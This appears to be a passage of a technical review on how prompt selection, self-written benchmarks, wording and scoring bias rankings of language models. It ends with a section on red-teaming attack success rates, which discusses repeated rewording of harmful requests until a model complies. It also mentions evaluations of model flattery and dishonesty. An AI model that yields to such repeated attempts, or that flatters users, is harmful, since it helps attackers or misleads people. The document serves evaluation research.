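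MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam, excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Its makers later reviewed the remaining questions. Li had results on the original exam, MMLU, for five of the eight models. These five scored 1.68 points lower on the questions that MMLU-Pro kept than models outside the panel with similar overall accuracy. None of the 53,130 possible groups of five comparable outside models did as badly. The effect on individual panel models ranged from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of about one point for Yi-6B. Four of the eight panel models were Llama 2 models. The later review also removed questions, so the panel may not account for the whole difference.

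When Li counted only the kept questions, 261 of the 2,775 pairs among the five panel members and 70 outsiders swapped places, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. Most of the swaps involved models that scored about as well as guessing would on the kept questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped, which is no more than chance would produce.

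The clearest reversals appeared when Li added models that other developers had built from the panel members. Sampling error could not explain 36 of these reversals, and in all 36 the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Readers therefore have reason to worry about the filter when they compare a Llama 2 descendant with an unrelated model of similar strength on MMLU-Pro, but little reason when they compare two strong, unrelated models.

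### Benchmarks screened against current models

Some developers now filter benchmark questions with their own models and disclose this. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's benchmark of olympiad problems and research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote the questions, and the team discarded or revised those that OpenAI's internal models answered well. Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be biased against these models relative to others. OpenAI called it "somewhat biased" in its announcement, but neither source estimates the size of the bias or names the internal models.

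GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad problems, with 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%. The filter probably worked against OpenAI's models, so it can't easily explain GPT-5.2's lead and could have hidden a larger one. A one-point lead means little anyway, since it amounts to a single question on the public set of 100. GPT-5 also graded the answers and may have favoured those from OpenAI's models. A developer that filters with its own models at least puts them at a disadvantage, whereas filtering with a competitor's models would make its own look better than they are.

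*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architectural representation, names the four models it used for screening: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. The team generated 2,200 candidate questions, discarded those that three or more of the models answered correctly, and sent the remaining 1,013 to people for review. All four models missed 147 of these, exactly one solved 256, and exactly two solved 610, so their average score before the review was about 36%. A fifth model of equal ability would probably score higher, because the team removed no questions on account of its correct answers. A fair comparison of all five would use every valid candidate, including the easy ones.

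Filtering can also remove one model's shortcuts but leave those of others in place. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers filtered multiple-choice legal questions until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 could no longer guess the answers from the options alone. With the questions hidden, Haiku 4.5 got 20.4% right, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% right on the same items. If both models took the full test, part of any lead for GPT-5.6 could come from clues in the options rather than knowledge of the law.

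Evaluators can check for such effects, but they need a good control group. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to filter its data. To check whether the filtering had given those families an advantage, the paper compared 15 of their models with three from other families. It cites Claude Sonnet 4 scoring lower than Claude Opus 4.1 as one piece of evidence against such an advantage. But Opus 4.1 may simply be the safer model, and differences in safety could also explain any gap between the five families and the other models. Li's comparison on MMLU-Pro is more convincing because it measures how much each model's score changed between the full set and the filtered set, relative to models that were about equally good on the full set.

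### Picking prompts that separate models

A question that every model answers correctly costs money but doesn't help rank the models. Many evaluators therefore prefer prompts with high separability, meaning those on which the models' results differ clearly. This makes the prompt set depend on the models being compared, although it differs from picking prompts that one model fails.

The mildest filter drops questions that the models used for filtering all solve or all fail. This can't change the order of those models, because each loses the same number of correct answers, but it can change where other models rank. Li cites a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Researchers rescored the top 30 submissions on only the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved. The scores spread out, and three neighbouring pairs swapped places. Each swap must have involved at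 least one of the ten lower submissions, because this filter can't reorder the top 20. Statistical tests found no significant difference between any neighbouring pair before or after filtering, so the wider gaps made the ranking look more certain than it was.

Stronger selection can change how the models rank. Suppose judges prefer model A to model B 60% of the time on 85% of prompts, and only 10% of the time on the other 15%. A's overall win rate is 52.5%. The judges' preferences are much clearer on the smaller group, so an evaluator who wants prompts that separate the models might draw half the test from it. A's win rate on that test is 35%, so B appears to be far ahead, although it has the advantage on only 15% of the original prompts.

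The choice of prompts can also favour a whole family of models. Li describes work by Lee and colleagues on two families, descended from Llama and Qwen, that were almost tied on two benchmarks. Lee and colleagues sorted new questions by two features that predict which family does better. Either family could lead by six to eleven points, depending on which end of the list the questions came from.

In November 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues published a method that uses predictions to pick prompts but keeps the original target win rate. It compares two models at a time and keeps a running total of the evidence for each. Before each comparison, Gemini 3.6 Flash reads the candidate prompts and the earlier verdicts and predicts which model people will prefer on each prompt. The method then draws a prompt at random, giving higher probabilities to prompts with a clear predicted preference.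 A person judges the two answers, and the comparison stops when the evidence for either model reaches a fixed threshold.

As the evidence builds up, the method increasingly draws prompts predicted to favour the model already in the lead. This alone would badly bias the comparison, so the method gives less weight to evidence from prompts that were more likely to be drawn than under random sampling from the target population. (The section on choosing and assigning prompts explains this reweighting.) With this correction, the chance of declaring the wrong winner stays below a limit set in advance, such as 5%, even if the predictions are poor, though the comparison then takes longer.

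The full method ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the available human judgments. On Arena data, its ranking agreed with 61.0% of people's preferences, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to all the data. Picking prompts accounts for only part of the reduction in judgments. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested prompt selection separately, it needed fewer judgments than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials, and on the Arena data this advantage could have been due to chance. The method also saves judgments by using a sorting algorithm, which avoids comparing every pair of models, and by accepting a higher risk of error where a comparison needs many judgments or the models are nearly tied.

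Two other ways of picking prompts did worse than drawing them at random. One chose prompts for which the winner was hardest to predict, and it needed fewer judgments than random drawing in only 12% to 38% of trials. The other chose prompts for which the two models' answers had the least wording in common, although such answers can still be equally good. It needed fewer judgments than random drawing in 41% to 44% of trials.

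### Questions that a contestant wrote

A model tends to score higher when it writes the test questions itself. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) called this self-bias and measured it in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, with answer keys, and all seven took every test.

Some of these tests were harder than others, so Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group on the same test. A value of 1.10 means the model's accuracy was 10% higher than the group's average. They then subtracted the corresponding value on a test written by people (MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language). This difference, the self-bias, averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averages 60%, a self-bias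 of 0.103 corresponds to about 6 percentage points.

To find the causes, they changed one part of the test at a time. To test the effect of language style, they had a model reword questions that people had written. To test the effect of the choice of questions, which they call question domain, they kept the model's own questions but had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reword and answer them. To test the effect of the answer key, they kept the human questions and used the contestant's answers as the key.

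| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Language style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Question domain | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| All together | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. This sum is somewhat larger than the self-bias of the complete test, so the parts presumably overlap.

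Wrong labels were by far the largest part. A model that makes a mistake while writing the answer key often makes the same mistake while taking the test, and so gets credit for a wrong answer. o3-mini marked about 12% of the labels as wrong. If a model repeats half of those mistakes, it gains about 6 points for wrong answers, while a rival that answers the same questions correctly gets no credit for them.

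In the first section's terms, question domain is a selection effect and language style is a wording effect, while wrong labels are closer to bias in the judge. Together, the choice and wording of the questions explain about a third of the self-bias in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. These figures are approximate, partly because o3-mini was used in place of the human annotators. Yuan and colleagues also found signs that the human-written tests were in some models' training data, which would raise those models' scores there and make their self-bias look smaller than it is.

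### Translation tests that ranked their own makers first

Translation has no single correct answer, so a test of it needs a judge instead of an answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of several languages. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text judged its translations. On average across four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), each model ranked first on the benchmark it had written and judged.

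Xu and colleagues measured a model's self-bias as its rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means the model did better on its own benchmark. To separate the effect of the test set from that of the judge, they repeated the measurement with MetricX-QE, an independent program for scoring translations, as the judge.

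| Model | Own test set, independent judge | Own test set, own judging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

The test set seems to account for most of GPT-4.1's self-bias, about half of Gemini's and less than a fifth of Claude's. An independent judge would therefore remove most of Claude's self-bias but little of GPT-4.1's. This breakdown is rough, because MetricX-QE may rank translations differently from the models for reasons unrelated to self-bias. The true order of the three models is also unknown, so Xu and colleagues used the two other models' benchmarks in its place, which have their own biases.

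The likely cause is that models write repetitively in languages they know poorly. Each model's texts resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. At least ten four-word sequences were repetitions in 22% of Gemini's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

The bias was much weaker for texts in English, which all three models write well. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, it was never larger than 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge chat prompts like those on Arena. For English and Korean prompts, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. Someone who uses a model to write English prompts probably has less to fear than the translation results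 suggest, though these tests covered only three models. (Automated auditors, which write attacks on other models, appear in the section on red-teaming.)

### How much bias the remedies leave

Yuan and colleagues tried several remedies in turn. They pooled the topics that the different models had suggested, had the models reword each other's questions, and let each model correct its answer key after seeing how the others had answered. Finally, they mixed questions from several models into one test, either in equal shares or with more weight on some writers. The average self-bias after each step was:

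| Method | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording by other models | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Corrected answer keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, plus questions from several models in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| The same, with weighted shares | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

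Most of the bias remained after the questions were improved one by one, but using questions from several models removed most of the rest. This works mainly because each model has an advantage only on the questions it wrote. If five models each write a fifth of the test, each has that advantage on only a fifth of the questions, and the others have similar advantages on theirs. In one set of tests, the remaining bias was 0.031 when three models wrote equal shares of the questions and 0.008 when seven did.

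These figures cover only the models that wrote the questions. A model in the comparison that wrote none could still be at a small disadvantage, because it has no questions of its own to offset the writers' advantages. The evaluator can avoid this by having every model being compared write the same number of questions, or by using only writers that are not in the comparison.

The weighted version lowered the bias further by giving more questions to writers whose tests rank the models much as the mixed test does. Because the method has no outside standard, it would also give fewer questions to a writer that was right when the others were wrong. Across all settings, the complete method reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A correlation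 of 0.83 still leaves room for disagreement with the human benchmarks for reasons other than self-bias.

Labels from people would presumably reduce the self-bias a great deal, since wrong labels account for the largest part of it, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test them. The nearest evidence is their measurement of question domain, for which o3-mini supplied both the wording and the labels. The self-bias that remained was 0.025 in mathematics and 0.008 in language understanding, or about 24% and 13% of the original. Letting the models correct their own answer keys was much less effective, raising the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

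For translation, Xu and colleagues tried keeping only the 50 texts out of 200 that were least similar to the writer's other texts. With the independent judge, most of the self-bias remained for Gemini (−0.170, compared with −0.207 for 50 random texts) and GPT-4.1 (−0.195, compared with −0.240). Claude's went from −0.053 to 0.045, so it no longer favoured itself. Xu and colleagues suggest having a different model reword the texts, but they didn't test this and warn that it could introduce the second model's biases. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, rewording by other models reduced self-bias by about 11% in mathematics and not at all in common sense.

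Self-bias matters less when the models being compared differ widely in performance, or when the model that wrote the benchmark isn't one of them. Xu and colleagues also had Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude write benchmarks to test three weaker open models. Gemma 3 came first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third on all three benchmarks, although Qwen3 scored unusually low on GPT-4.1's.

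## The same question in different words

Evaluators who agree on which questions to ask must still decide how to phrase them, how to lay out the answer options and in what order to list them. To measure how much these decisions matter, researchers keep a question's content fixed, vary its form, and give every version to every model. Survey researchers run similar tests, called split-ballot experiments, but each respondent answers only one version. As with the choice of questions, the ranking changes only when a version suits some models better than others.

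### When two versions ask the same thing

Researchers need a rule for deciding whether two prompts ask the same question. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, treat two prompts as equivalent if their writer intended them to convey the same meaning. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a change to a prompt if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. They had a language model check samples of the altered questions, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds of change, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, all the crucial information was still there.

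A rule that rewordings must keep the same correct answer works for exams but not for open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. A casual request for advice may call for a different reply from a formal one, so some of the difference in a model's replies may be reasonable.

Most researchers have a model write the paraphrases and then ask people to remove the bad ones. This filtering may matter less than one would expect. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 versions of the instructions for each task, and rejected about 10% of them on one benchmark and 16% on another. The models being tested ranked almost identically with and without the rejected versions.

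### Small changes to a multiple-choice exam

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam, then made small changes to the exam's format. Some models moved by as many as eight places in the ranking. The models are long out of date, but the study is still widely cited.

One change was to put the correct answer in the same position for every question. When it was always option B, Llama 2 7B Chat's score rose from 46% to 69%, moving it from tenth place to second. When it was always option A, the base version of the same model went from last place to a virtual tie for first. These models evidently favoured certain letters regardless of the question. Nobody would publish a test with every answer in the same position, so this result shows a bias in the models more than a choice that evaluators face.

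Shuffling the options at random is more realistic. When Alzahrani and colleagues did this for three subjects, Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. But chance could explain much of that fall, because seven of the 11 models scored between 33% and 40% on the shuffled questions, and with only a few hundred questions the standard error is nearly 3 points. Replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols also reordered the models, as did changing the scoring method.

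Changing the wording of the prompt had very little effect on the rankings. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed the name of the subject from the instructions, and separately ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", the correlation between the old and new rankings stayed above 0.9. The well-known eight-place shift in rankings is therefore evidence about the effects of answer order, symbols and scoring, and hardly about phrasing.

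### Hundreds of phrasings per task

Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on different phrasings of 39 tasks, collecting about 6.5 million answers. They used Kendall's *W* to measure how similar the model rankings were across phrasings. *W* is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every phrasing and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

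The same edit could have opposite effects on closely related models, which can reverse their ranking. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instructions lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Some of the disagreement must be noise, because Mizrahi and colleagues tested each phrasing on only 100 examples. In 15 of 25 tasks they found a pair of phrasings whose rankings were negatively correlated, but searching a couple of hundred phrasings for the most discordant pair will turn up extreme cases. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because differences between phrasings were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should use many phrasings per task, and most later researchers have accepted this.

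### Larger and newer tests

Earlier studies mostly varied one feature of the prompt at a time. Habba and colleagues varied five at once: 13 phrasings, six styles of numbering the options, seven ways of separating them, six ways of ordering them, and zero or five worked examples, for a total of 6,552 versions of each question. The researchers took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected about 250 million answers from small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

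OLMo's scores on the same HellaSwag questions ranged from 1% to 99%. However, one of the six orders always put the correct answer first. A model that tends to pick the first option would score close to 100% on that version, so this tendency may account for much of the range. Phrasing alone had a far smaller effect. Mistral 7B's average scores varied by about 8 points across phrasings. Worked examples made all the models' scores steadier, but scores on the same questions could still vary by more than 20 points.

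Romanou and colleagues included two much stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested several versions of each kind of change on six multiple-choice exams and recorded the largest fall in accuracy. The averages over the six exams, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
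| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered all of these models' scores by fairly similar amounts, but paraphrasing barely lowered most of them. The exception was GPT-5, whose score fell 5.7 points with its worst paraphrase. Claude's fell 0.4 points with its worst, so the gap between the two could shift by about 5 points depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its scores might be steadier with more reasoning.

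They also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure sounds worse than it is because it counts any swap, including one between two models that were practically tied. They ran each version only once, so some of the swaps would presumably have happened even if they had repeated the original test unchanged. The correlations between rankings are more informative. They were lowest, at 0.63 to 0.67, when the researchers put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and were 0.87 to 0.91 when the researchers split words or added spaces around punctuation.

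### Rankings for bias and alignment

Wording can also affect which model looks fairer. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) used ten prompt formats to ask 26 open models questions about stereotypes. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype.

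For questions about gender without worked examples, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the model rankings from two prompt formats ranged from 0.26 to 0.82 for accuracy and from 0.43 to 0.77 for bias when the question was ambiguous, meaning the text didn't contain the answer. When the text did contain the answer, the lowest correlation for bias was −0.09, so those two formats ranked the models in practically unrelated orders. Adding four worked examples raised this minimum to 0.51. A model that answers at random gets a bias score near zero, just as a fair model does, so weak models may have made these rankings less stable than rankings of strong models would be.

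A prompt's tone also affects results. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* that informal wording lowered measured bias, by up to 8.33% for Llama 2 13B, and that style affected larger models more than smaller ones.

There is much less evidence about alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery. In a small test in 2026, 14 models answered reworded versions of a handful of questions about honesty, persuasion and flattery. The data were very noisy, and most kinds of rewording had no consistent effect across models. But on the flattery questions, almost every model's answers varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. The test had only two or three original questions per evaluation, too few to show whether rewording would change a ranking of models by safety.

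### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that many of these results came from the scoring. A common method for multiple-choice exams checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, without letting it write an answer. Another method searches the model's answer for an exact string, so it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. If a new phrasing leads a model to write "The answer is Paris" instead of "B", a rigid scorer marks the correct answer as a mistake.

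To test this, they gave seven models 12 versions of the prompts for six benchmarks and scored the results in two ways. One was the usual automatic method. For the other, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. They then calculated the average rank correlation between pairs of phrasings. The usual method for the three multiple-choice exams worked only with the four open models, so the fairest comparison uses the same four for both methods:

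| Exam | Usual scoring, four models | Model as judge, same four models | Model as judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, nearly all the instability disappeared. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across phrasings fell from 28 points to half a point. On the MATH benchmark, the usual scoring program already recognises equivalent formulas. The correlation there was 0.96 whether the program or a judge scored the answers, which supports the explanation.

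The result for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is less reassuring. The correlation of 0.90 for all seven models is high largely because the three added models differ clearly in strength from the other four. Among the original four, it was only 0.50. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 means considerably more reshuffling. These four probably scored close together on such hard questions, so small changes would be enough to reorder them.

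Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with each question asked in all 12 phrasings. On ARC-Challenge, the model was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the questions. On GPQA this was true of only 52%, so wording changed whether the model was right on about half of the hard questions, even with careful human marking. The average score can stay the same if as many answers improve as get worse.

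The experiment changed the answer format along with the scoring method. With a judge, the models could write out an answer, while the usual method for the multiple-choice exams only compared the probabilities of the options. Some of the added stability may come from letting the models answer freely rather than from the judge.

### Which earlier results still stand

Alzahrani and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of each letter, so Hua and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for much of what happened when rare symbols replaced the letters. It doesn't account for the effect of reordering the options, because the 12 phrasings didn't change their order. Hida and colleagues also took the most probable letter as the answer, so their rankings might well be steadier with written answers, but Hua and colleagues didn't test questions about bias.

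It is unclear how much scoring contributed to the differences Mizrahi and colleagues found between phrasings. They required an exact match on the reasoning tasks, which exaggerates sensitivity to phrasing. Yet results differed most between phrasings on the simple language tasks, which were scored by a separate program. That program had at least one error, so scoring may have contributed there too.

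The effect of typos in Romanou and colleagues' tests is the hardest to attribute to scoring errors. A typo in the question doesn't change the form of the answer, so the scorer is unlikely to reject more correct answers. But their finding that paraphrases are mostly harmless fits well with Hua and colleagues' conclusion. Together, the newer results suggest that sensible rewording matters much less for strong models than the early studies implied, at least on questions with a known answer. Rewording can still change the ranking of models that are nearly equal in strength.

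When a model judges the answers, the wording of its own instructions can also affect the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judges two equivalent sets of instructions for the same ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed on several of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found frequent changes of rank on reading comprehension, but rewording the judge's instructions never changed the ranking on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. Hua and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, which makes the task easier, and a second judge model produced almost the same results.

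### Using paraphrases to filter out inconsistent comparisons

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, use different phrasings of a prompt to decide which comparisons to keep, instead of averaging over them. They are concerned about cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the Bradley-Terry model produces a single ranking, which cannot match all three verdicts.

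They had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 MT-Bench questions. For each of the resulting 400 prompts, a judge compared all 190 pairs of 20 models. They then counted the cycles of three or four models under each prompt, kept the half of the prompts in each category with the fewest cycles, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to samples of what remained. To see whether this helped, they measured the distance to Arena's ranking, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed):

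| Method | GPT-5 as judge | Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| With paraphrases, no filtering | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| With paraphrases, fewest cycles kept | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| The same, at most two versions per question | 0.070 | 0.076 |

The filtered ranking was the closest to Arena's on average, but not in every category. On humanities questions with GPT-5 as the judge, its distance was 0.061, compared with 0.044 without filtering.

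The filter can keep all five versions of one question and none of another. When Huang and colleagues limited it to two versions per question (last row of the table), its advantage over no filtering disappeared with GPT-5 as the judge and shrank by about half with Prometheus. Part of the gain may therefore come from relying on fewer questions that happen to agree with Arena.

The filter also changes what the comparison measures. Cycles can come from a careless judge, but they can also arise because the models are about equally good at a task, or good at different parts of it. Dropping prompts that produce cycles leaves the ones on which the models are easy to rank, much like the selection for separability in the previous section. The method is reasonable for finding questions that deserve a second look, but if it is used to produce the final ranking, that ranking covers only the prompts that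 pass the filter instead of the population the evaluator meant to study.

### How many phrasings to use

If an evaluator uses one phrasing for a whole test, adding questions doesn't remove its effect. Suppose A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 3 points between phrasings, and that the choice of questions adds an independent error of 2 points. With *P* phrasings, the standard error of the lead is

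√(3²/*P* + 2²)

This is 3.6 points with one phrasing, 2.5 with four, 2.2 with twelve and 2.0 with a hundred. The first few phrasings help a lot, and after about ten the money is better spent on more questions. Hua and colleagues' experience points the same way, since 12 phrasings of ARC-Challenge gave nearly the same results as more than 100. (A later section compares the effect of wording with other sources of variation.)

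Testing a model with several phrasings need not cost more than testing it with one. Mizrahi and colleagues saved money on OpenAI's models by picking a random phrasing for each example instead of running every phrasing on every example. Models being compared should all get the same phrasing of a given question.

The phrasings should resemble what the target population would type, including typos if real users make them, and the evaluator should fix the list before seeing any scores. The benchmark's original wording is only one option, and it often produces higher scores than other wordings would. In Mizrahi and colleagues' test of four OpenAI models, it gave a higher score than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. It also helps to read some of the answers marked wrong before attributing a large change in score to the wording, because the scoring may be at fault.

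### Average, best or worst

A model's average score across phrasings estimates how well it does when nobody controls the wording, so it suits a public comparison or a chatbot whose users type what they like. Its score with the best phrasing is relevant to a company that will write one set of instructions, tune it for the chosen model and keep it. The model with the highest average may not be the one with the highest best score. In Mizrahi and colleagues' simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA did about as well as those based on T5 when each had its best phrasing, but tended to score lower on average because many phrasings made them fail almost completely. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74% with its best phrasing and 17% on average.

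Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, best × (1 − (best − average)), for platforms that need both a high best score and consistent results across prompts. Falcon's combined score on the rhyming task would be 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. The combined score is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't estimate any actual user's success rate, so the best and average scores are more useful separately.

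The best score is biased upwards if the evaluator uses the same questions to pick the phrasing and measure its score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% with every phrasing, and the evaluator tests each phrasing on a fresh set of 100 questions. The standard error is 4 points, so the best of 12 phrasings will score about 86% on average, and the best of 200 about 91%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the winning phrasing on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) treats any ranking of phrasings as uncertain, because the differences between them are often small compared with the noise. Habba and colleagues found that choosing the best wording, numbering style and other features separately worked better than taking the best complete prompt they had observed, unless they had tens of millions of answers to choose from.

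The worst score has the opposite bias, and it falls further as the evaluator tries more phrasings, so every model has to be tested with the same number of them. "Worst score" can mean either the score on the single worst phrasing across the whole test or the share of questions the model gets right under every phrasing, which is far stricter. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering correctly each time would score about 90% with any one of ten phrasings, but would get only about 35% of questions right under all ten.

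Cao and colleagues argued in 2024 that the worst case is more informative than the average because it gives a lower bound on what a model can do. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites their result for Llama 2 70B Chat, which scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best. For most purposes the worst case is too pessimistic, since few users happen to pick the worst wording for every question. It is a better guide when a single failure has serious consequences, or when someone can keep rewording a harmful request until the model complies.

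## Red-teaming: comparing models attacked with different prompts

Red-teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour by rewording a request until the model complies. Two models therefore rarely receive the same prompts, even when the red-teamer has the same goals for both.

Suppose model A faces prompt *i* and model B faces prompt *j*. In the first section's notation, the difference between their scores is

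Y<sub>Ai</sub> − Y<sub>Bj</sub> = (a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>) + (d<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>j</sub>) + (g<sub>Ai</sub> − g<sub>Bj</sub>)

When the models are attacked with different prompts, the middle term doesn't cancel as it would in a crossed design. If the attacks on A are harder to resist on average, A will look less safe than it is.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Red-teamers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of their goals that the judge considers achieved. A goal might be to get help with a phishing website. Despite its name, the rate counts goals rather than individual attacks, and a red-teamer may make hundreds of attempts at one goal.

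Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate as an estimate. Its value lies in what it suggests about attacks nobody has tried yet, just as a clinical trial's survival rate is useful for future patients. The evaluator therefore has to say which untried attacks the estimate is meant to cover.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model for this, with three parts. The success criterion defines exactly which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals sets which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets, so it serves as the target population. The conditions cover what the attackers know, what resources they have and what they may do, including whether they can develop attacks on the model itself or must carry them over from another model.

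Two attack success rates are comparable if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. The researchers found well-known red-teaming papers that fail this condition, with mismatches like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A rate lacks measurement validity if the listed goals don't represent the intended distribution, or if the judge misapplies the success criterion.

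### How the number of attempts changes the estimand

If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

A 2023 paper by Huang, Gupta and colleagues compared two attack methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the lower rate, they generated one final response to each harmful request. For the other, they generated 392 and kept the response that a scoring model rated highest, which is close to counting the attack as successful if any of the 392 attempts succeeded. By that standard, an attack that works only 1% of the time on a single attempt would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates measure different things, so comparing them can't show which method is better.

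The counting rule can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with any request each time:

| Attempts per request | Attack success rate for A | Attack success rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 63.6% |

B is safer against people who ask once, and A is safer against people who keep trying. If an evaluator reports only "the attack success rate", readers can't tell whether it was measured with single or repeated attempts.

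Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models under at least 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts varied widely. Under some settings, many more requests had a small chance of success, which hardly affects the single-attempt rate but greatly raises the 49-attempt rate.

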